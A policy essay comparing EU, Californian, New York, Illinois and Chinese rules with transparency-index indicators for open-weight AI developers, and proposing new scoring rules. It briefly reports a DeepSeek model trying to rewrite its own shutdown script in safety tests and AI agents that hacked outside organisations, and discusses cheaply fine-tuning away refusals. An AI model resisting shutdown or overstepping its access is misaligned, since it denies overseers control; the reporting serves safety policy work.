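
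The exemption removes the two duties that bear most directly on risk. An exempt provider still has to summarise its training data, but it doesn't have to hand over safety test results, and the conditions for exemption don't require it to have any. A hospital building a chatbot is entitled to a document about the model's limitations if the model is closed, but not if it is an exempt open model.

According to the Act's introductory recitals, the training summary and copyright policy remain compulsory because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. An open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about risk either, but the Act doesn't make risk disclosure compulsory for smaller models.

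The Commission interprets the licence conditions fairly strictly in its guidelines. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. The MIT licence for DeepSeek-R1 and the Apache 2.0 licence for IBM's Granite should qualify. Meta's Llama 4 licence should not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions, which the Open Source AI Definition does not.

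Charging for the model also ends the exemption. But according to the recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, offering a model through an open repository doesn't in itself count as making money from it.

### When a model has systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which under the Act means capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

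Outsiders can estimate the number of operations with a common rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the V3 technical report. The estimate is therefore 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. By the same method, Alibaba's largest Qwen 3 model comes to about half the threshold.

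Both models therefore probably qualify for the exemption, and their developers' low FMTI scores on risk are compatible with EU law. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that developers of leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have the full systemic-risk duties, even if the models are open. Parameter count is a poor guide, because the Act's presumption depends on the computing used in training. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and still seems to fall well short of the threshold. Newer and much larger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, may well exceed it.

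The Act's recitals say that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model above the threshold from the duties. They also say providers should notify the AI Office early about models they plan to release openly, because enforcing the rules may be harder after release. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the results.

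Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an open model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who shares an "uncensored" copy will almost never have a provider's duties.

The law also gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. All five open-weight flagships in the 2025 FMTI came out before the 2025 cutoff.

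### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act states its systemic-risk duties in a few lines. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into detailed commitments that companies can sign voluntarily.

A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes two main documents. The *framework* describes how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. The *model report* describes how the company applied that process to a particular model, including the risks it identified, how it tested for them, its mitigations, and its reasons for releasing the model. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

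Signatories send both documents to the AI Office, normally submitting the model report by the time of release. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. A published summary of a model report must describe the test results and mitigations, but only at a high level.

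Some of the Code's rules take open release into account. Mitigations must suit how the company distributes the model and withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. This standard is hard to meet for open weights because no known safeguard reliably survives determined retraining. The company has to protect weights against theft only until it releases them, a rule that makes much more sense for open models than the FMTI's indicator on theft.

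The Code's separate transparency chapter covers providers of all general-purpose models. It encourages them to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators and customers, but doesn't require them to. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires model developers to disclose little to the public. Wan's co-author Rishi Bommasani, who leads the FMTI, also helped write the Code.

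### Who has signed

When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper in late 2025, IBM was the only one of the five open-weight developers in the FMTI that had signed the Code. That was still true in September 2026, when the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including IBM but not AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

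We can learn little from IBM's signature about how the Code treats risky open models. IBM's Granite 3.3 has 8 billion parameters and would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, 14 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The safety chapter therefore almost certainly doesn't apply to it. Mistral, Google and OpenAI have also signed the Code and release open-weight models, and they may be better test cases.

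Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission in some other way that they comply. A separate code, easily confused with this one, covers labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu reports that Meta did sign that one, while the Chinese model developers did not.

Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher than other companies in the 2025 FMTI, counting xAI as a signatory. The Code probably didn't cause this gap, because it came out halfway through the FMTI's work. But Wan and colleagues do think it has influenced what companies write about. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the Code named it as a systemic risk.

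### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The safety questions covered protection against theft, outside testers' access to models, and monitoring after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies,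 including some that hadn't published the compulsory summary of their training data.

The Commission didn't name the companies, so we can't tell whether any open-weight developer had to answer the safety questions. The known cases concern closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. By early December, the EU seems not to have issued any fines under these rules.

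In September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open-weight model, that could mean taking down the official download page and stopping the developer's hosted service. Nobody could recall the copies people already have, so the AI Office has the most influence over an open-weight developer before release.

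### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU does, but from fewer companies. Its main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's and about 30 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

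A covered company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it considers them too high, how it applies mitigations and how it uses outside testers. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside testers took part. A company with a large enough model but less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

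The law limits *catastrophic risk* to single incidents that would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to involve a model that assists with weapons, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The seven risks on IBM's list, such as discrimination and leaks of personal information, are unlikely to meet this definition.

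SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It treats a model as deployed once other people can use, modify or copy it, which clearly includes making the weights available for download. The rule that a developer's framework must address theft covers only unreleased weights, so it fits open models well. Open-weight developers often argue that they can disregard the risk from information that is already public, but the law allows this only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't dismiss the risk just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

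Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes that SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses to retrain a model towards the threshold, along with the computing used to train the original. Moonshot would therefore have to count both the training of Kimi K3 and the extra training that produced K3.1 Pro. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is covered only if they use a frontier-scale amount of computing themselves.

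MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements of New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and California's SB 53 as nearly identical. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law seems to exempt open weights. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

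Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards, so a company with weak standards could still pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for audits and frameworks. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

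Federal law could still override all three state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued in July that the three states had in effect created a national framework without federal action. Congress doesn't seem to have passed a law overriding them since.

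### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must give the authorities a safety assessment. The accompanying national standard lists 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and privacy violations. DeepSeek has presumably assessed its app against such a list, but the rules don't require it to publish the results. They also don't seem to cover developers who release weights without offering a public service.

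China's rules may change. In September, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering curbs on Chinese models, even as President Xi promoted open-source AI abroad. Beijing does not seem to have since published a rule requiring open-weight developers to disclose risks to the public.

DeepSeek has published a 12-page summary, dated 3 December, of its policy for managing systemic risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company now requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights. Before an open release, it compares the model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones.

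Earlier safety ratings found that DeepSeek lacked this kind of written policy. The separate approval is sensible because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, and a downloaded copy runs without the provider's safeguards. In tests a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with those safeguards and 40% without them. The policy still doesn't replace test results for each model, and ChinaTechNews mentions no law that required DeepSeek to publish it.

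### Legal duties and index indicators

The table compares the FMTI's risk and mitigation indicators, plus two related indicators, with the strictest legal duties. The EU column lists the duties for a systemic-risk model whose provider follows the Code, and the state column lists those for a large frontier developer.

| Subject | EU | US states | Does the index ask for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Full account to the AI Office | Public framework on catastrophic risks | Yes: every risk considered, in public |
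| Risk test results | Details to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public summary of results | Yes: numerical results for most listed risks |
| Code and prompts to repeat risk tests | No public duty | No public duty | Yes |
| Outside testers | Details to the AI Office | Public summary of their involvement | Yes: names, payments and terms |
| Mitigations and the risks they address | Details to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public description of the general approach | Yes: a complete list matched to risks |
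| Effect of mitigations | Evidence to the AI Office | Public description of how the company reviews them | Yes: results before and after |
| Code and prompts to repeat mitigation tests | No public duty | No public duty | Yes |
| Protection against theft | Details to the AI Office, for unreleased weights | Public description, for unreleased weights | Slightly: specific measures |
| Risk thresholds | In the framework; sometimes a public summary | In the public framework | No |
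| Serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office | Reports to the state | No: a published reporting policy is enough |

The laws are stricter than the index in other ways. The FMTI gives developers credit for disclosing that they have no mitigations, but the EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to have them. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

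These comparisons apply to the most heavily regulated models. DeepSeek-R1 probably falls below all the computing thresholds, so on every row of the table, DeepSeek would have to publish more about R1's risks and mitigations to satisfy the index than to comply with any of these laws.

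## How should risk and mitigation indicators apply to open-weight developers?

All developers should answer the same index questions about what they knew before release, whether or not they publish their weights. Open-weight developers should be exempt only from questions about copies they can't see. Any developer whose model could help cause severe harm should have to disclose more. The scoring rules matter as much as the questions, because a rule meant to be fair to open developers can reward the ones that disclose least.

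### One standard, a lighter one or a stricter one

Wan and colleagues apply the same 100 questions to all 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI. The best argument for a single standard is that users need the same facts about any model. A hospital choosing between IBM's Granite and Anthropic's Claude needs to know which risks each company tested for and what it found. If IBM could skip some of these questions because its weights are public, the hospital couldn't compare the two.

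A single standard discourages some developers. One company declined to write a report for the 2025 index because its team was too busy, and another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses. The second objection is weak, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Lack of time is a more believable excuse for a small team, but the index offers little evidence of how small teams would cope because it leaves out universities and nonprofits.

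Supporters of a lighter standard argue that outsiders can test an open model and that small projects don't have the staff to answer long questionnaires. Critics of the FMTI largely shared this view in 2023.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about regulation in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They think open developers would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to follow rules that hold them responsible for how others use a model, because they can do little to monitor or prohibit that use. The paper's 25 authors include several members of the FMTI team and two of the index's 2023 critics, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, so this point has support on both sides of the earlier dispute.

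But the argument doesn't excuse a developer from disclosing what it did before release. The same paper recommends that open developers publish which safety practices they carry out and which they leave to others. It also notes that public weights allow outside risk evaluations but don't guarantee that anyone will do them.

The case for a stricter standard starts with the fact that nobody can recall released weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should release weights only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. It doesn't accept the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because models keep improving and the first clear sign of danger might come after a release.

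The web version of the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of access. It says open access may remain appropriate for most models. Only vetted researchers would get access to models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

Their best argument is that developers currently set their own standards, so one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. For example, they note that Anthropic flagged a potentially high weapons risk in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek openly released an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's own risk tests, so the example doesn't show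 that R1 was equally dangerous.

Their standard, read strictly, would also be very hard to meet. No known safeguard reliably survives determined retraining, so a developer with a dangerous model could almost never show that its mitigations were good enough. That may be the right result for some models, but it would make the policy closer to a ban than to a tier.

Much of this disagreement disappears for a transparency index, because strictness is easiest to justify before release and leniency after it. Özcan and colleagues describe the EU's Code of Practice as already leaning towards this distinction. Because open models are so difficult to monitor, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

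The main conflict is over small projects that release very capable models. Under a lighter standard, they would have to disclose less because they have few staff, but a dangerous model does the same harm regardless of the size of the team that built it. The questions a developer has to answer should therefore depend on the model's risk.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by how much it adds to existing risk. They analyse one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps adapted from computer security. They did not turn these steps into a disclosure form, but the last column below shows one way to do so for an imaginary open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws.

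| Step | What the analysis should establish | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A specific scenario, such as criminals without expert hackers looking for flaws in hospital software |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm people can already cause without open models | How well existing tools and closed models find the same flaws |
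| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | The defences it is counting on, such as software updates and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What the release would add | Results for the released model and a modified copy, next to those of existing tools |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders could adapt | Whether software makers had early access and how long they need to fix what the model finds |
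| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | The tests it couldn't run and the evidence that would change its decision |

Kapoor and colleagues apply the steps to two kinds of misuse and reach opposite conclusions. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no successful attack that used an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably block this misuse, because a request to find a flaw may come from an attacker or the software's owner.

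Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models considerably increase the risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the result, which people without technical skills can use far more easily than Photoshop. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible. They think authorities and platforms can still act against models built specifically for this purpose and against the images themselves.

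A developer therefore needs a separate, dated analysis for each serious risk, rather than one general statement that its model adds little risk. Since Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about software flaws, open-weight models have completed simulated attacks on company networks. Those simulations don't prove that criminals are succeeding with open models, but a developer releasing a model today shouldn't rely on the 2024 conclusion.

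Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found that six had left steps incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be sound but can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The same standard should apply to developers, so a company that skips the comparison with existing tools hasn't shown that its release is safe.

The framework is easier to use as a checklist than as a grade because, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out, it defines steps without setting exact assessment criteria. An index could check whether a developer had addressed all six steps, but it would need other rules to judge the quality of the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't account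 for risks nobody has thought of.

Developers can make a model look safer by choosing a favourable comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises marginal risk as a comparison with closed models or older technology. A new model might look harmless compared with the best closed model but dangerous compared with a search engine. Developers should report both comparisons and also compare the model with open models that people can already download.

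### Scoring choices and their weaknesses

The simplest way to handle an indicator that fits open-weight developers poorly is to mark it "not applicable" and divide by the number of indicators left. This would be reasonable for the FMTI's indicator on theft of the weights, which accounts for most of the published gap between open and closed developers on mitigations. But someone has to decide which indicators apply. Developers would be tempted to exclude the ones they would fail, and if scorers decide from the documentation, a developer can get more indicators excluded by documenting less. An index can largely avoid this by publishing the exemptions in advance and basing each one on a fact anyone can check, such as whether the weights are public.

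Another option is to keep every question and accept a good reason for missing information, as the FMTI already does in places. In Stanford CRFM's report on IBM, the company states that it doesn't use customers' prompts from its watsonx service to train Granite. IBM rightly earned the point for disclosing which user data it trains on, because a customer would want to know this.

The public learns less from other reasons. Wan and colleagues generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the developer is clear about the contract. The main problem with accepting reasons is that an explanation then counts as much as the information, so a developer that did no testing can score as well as one that did a lot.

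Scoring a model separately from its developer's hosted service would help people who download the weights. Partnership on AI notes that providers can control and monitor the use of models they offer through an API. With one combined score, a reader might assume that DeepSeek's filters protect every copy of R1, when they protect only DeepSeek's hosted service.

However, many people use open models through other companies, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, and neither score would cover those companies' protections. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with these hosts, which at least know which models they are running.

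When outsiders evaluate a developer's model, it would be better for an index to list the results beside the developer's score and give the developer a point for responding to them, whether it confirms the findings, disputes them or fixes the problem. Giving Z.ai points for the US government's evaluation of GLM-5.2, for example, would reward it for other people's work. Awarding points for outside evaluations would also put developers of obscure models at a disadvantage, because fewer people test those models.

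The last choice is whether to ask more of some developers than others. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use a version of this internally. They first test whether a model could enable severe harm, and a model that crosses that threshold needs further mitigations and an assessment of the remaining risk. Özcan and colleagues add a practical reason for tiers, which is that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others. Asking for the same evidence on all ten would waste effort on the small ones or demand too little of the large ones.

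Scaling by capability depends on developers testing their models, so a developer that avoids testing might stay in the lowest tier. An index could fix this by placing any large untested model in the higher tier until its developer shows that it belongs in a lower one.

Scaling by resources has a more serious flaw. California's revenue threshold spares small companies, but a small group can download a powerful model, train it a little further and publish something just as capable. A shortage of staff is a good reason to give a developer more time, a template or free help with testing, but not to let it leave out a serious risk.

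### A worked comparison

Two imaginary developers, a large company and a research group of five people, show how much the scoring rule can matter.

Both developers release open weights, list the risks they considered and publish test results for those risks. The company also describes its outside testers, its mitigations and how it protected the weights before release. It doesn't publish its test code or measure the effect of its mitigations.

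The research group publishes its test code but can't afford outside testers. It trained its model to refuse harmful requests but never measured whether the training worked. The group could candidly disclose the refusal training and these gaps, or it could publish only its risks, results and code. The table applies the FMTI's ten risk and mitigation questions to the company and to the group under each of these two choices.

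| Question | Company | Candid group | Silent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Published | Published | Published |
| Risk test results | Published | Published | Published |
| Code to repeat the risk tests | No answer | Published | Published |
| Independent testers before release | Published | Says it had none | No answer |
| Contracted evaluators | Published | Says it had none | No answer |
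| List of mitigations | Published | Published | No answer |
| Mitigations matched to risks | Published | No answer | No answer |
| Effect of mitigations | No answer | Says it didn't measure this | No answer |
| Code to repeat the mitigation tests | No answer | Says there were no tests | No answer |
| Protection against theft | Published | Says it had none | No answer |

Here are the scores under the present rule and two alternatives:

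| Rule | Company | Candid group | Silent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present FMTI rule | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Leave out questions that don't seem to apply | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Keep all ten and count evidence and explanations separately | 7 published, 0 explained, 3 unanswered | 4 published, 5 explained, 1 unanswered | 3 published, 0 explained, 7 unanswered |

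The current rule gives the research group a strong reason to be candid. But it also lets the group tie with the company, because three of the group's seven points come from saying that it had no independent testers, no contracted evaluators and no protection against theft. Readers who see only the totals won't know that outsiders tested the company's model but not the group's. The group gets no points for admitting that it never measured its mitigations, because the exceptions for those questions cover only developers that don't mitigate risk.

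Under the "not applicable" rule, the silent group scores 100%. The theft question drops out for everyone because the weights are public, and the questions about outside testers drop out for this group because it had none. The scorers also find no mitigations in the group's documentation, so they leave out the four remaining mitigation questions. If the group discloses its refusal training, those four questions count again, it earns only one of them, and its score falls to 57%.

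The arithmetic works this way for any developer. One that earns *s* points on *n* questions, and has *k* of the questions it missed left out, gets a score of:

*s* / (*n* − *k*)

If the developer has earned at least one point, this is higher than *s* / *n* and rises with each missed question removed.

The third rule works best because the company leads on published information, the candid group gets visible credit for explaining its gaps, and no one benefits from silence. But news reports would probably quote only the first number, on which the candid group beats the silent one by a single point. Showing the number of unanswered questions just as prominently would help, because the candid group has 1 and the silent group has 7.

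### Reworded indicators for open releases

Some existing indicators miss the main risks of an open release, and better scoring can't fix that. The seven indicators below would replace or extend them. Developers would still answer the existing questions about their lists of risks, test results and outside testers.

Asking about modified copies has some precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records whether companies release frontier weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, and Casper and colleagues consider tests of modified models necessary for judging the real risks of a release. In the table, "new" marks a requirement synthesized from the evidence rather than taken from a published proposal.

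| Indicator | What earns the point | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | A dated analysis of each severe risk, published with the weights, that covers all six steps of the marginal-risk framework and explains why the developer chose an open release | Steps from Kapoor and colleagues; the duty to publish is new |
| Modified versions | Test results after someone removes the model's refusals and after harmful fine-tuning, with the methods, time and cost | Tests from Casper and colleagues; the reporting rule is new |
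| Measured mitigation effects | Results with and without each main mitigation, including data filtering, for the exact files released | Adapted from Wan and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum; covering data filtering and the exact files is new |
| Division of responsibility | A list of the protections in the weights, those that exist only on the developer's service, and those it leaves to others | Adapted from Kapoor and colleagues |
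| Guidance for hosts | Instructions for companies that host the model on filters, monitoring, reporting abuse and replacing unsafe versions | New |
| Staged release | Who had early access, for how long, whether they could modify the model, and what the developer changed as a result | Staging from Casper and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations; the reporting rule is new |
| Reporting harms | A public channel that accepts reports about any copy, including modified ones, and a yearly summary of reports and responses | Adapted from Wan and colleagues; covering modified copies and the yearly summary are new |

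The indicator on modified versions includes the time and cost of an attack because "tamper-resistant" means little without them. Casper and colleagues note that even a safeguard that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning might fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. An attacker can vary the training data, the number of steps and the training method, and a safeguard that withstands one combination may fail against another. Developers can't test every combination, so they should say which ones they tried.

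These low costs also weaken the argument that small projects can't do this work. The research group in the example could probably afford a basic fine-tuning test, though not a panel of biologists. To assess weapons risks, it would need help from a government institute or a larger partner. If it asked for help and didn't receive it, it could say so in its answer.

Some details of these tests could help attackers. The Centre for Future Generations warns that releasing training data with a model can make it easier to retrain the model for harmful purposes, and a recipe for removing safeguards could do the same. The developer should be able to earn the point with a summary of its method if it gives an independent tester the full details and the tester confirms that the summary is accurate.

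The indicator on mitigation effects doesn't give extra credit for using a stronger mitigation. UK AISI has rated techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, but describes the ratings as its technical researchers' best guesses. The ratings are useful for deciding what to try first, but an index would do better to require each developer's own measurements than to build those guesses into a score.

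Most open-weight developers would score poorly on these indicators at first, judging by how little Casper and colleagues found in their documentation. Some may have used safeguards without mentioning them, but they would still score poorly on a transparency index, because people who download the model can't take into account safeguards they don't know about.
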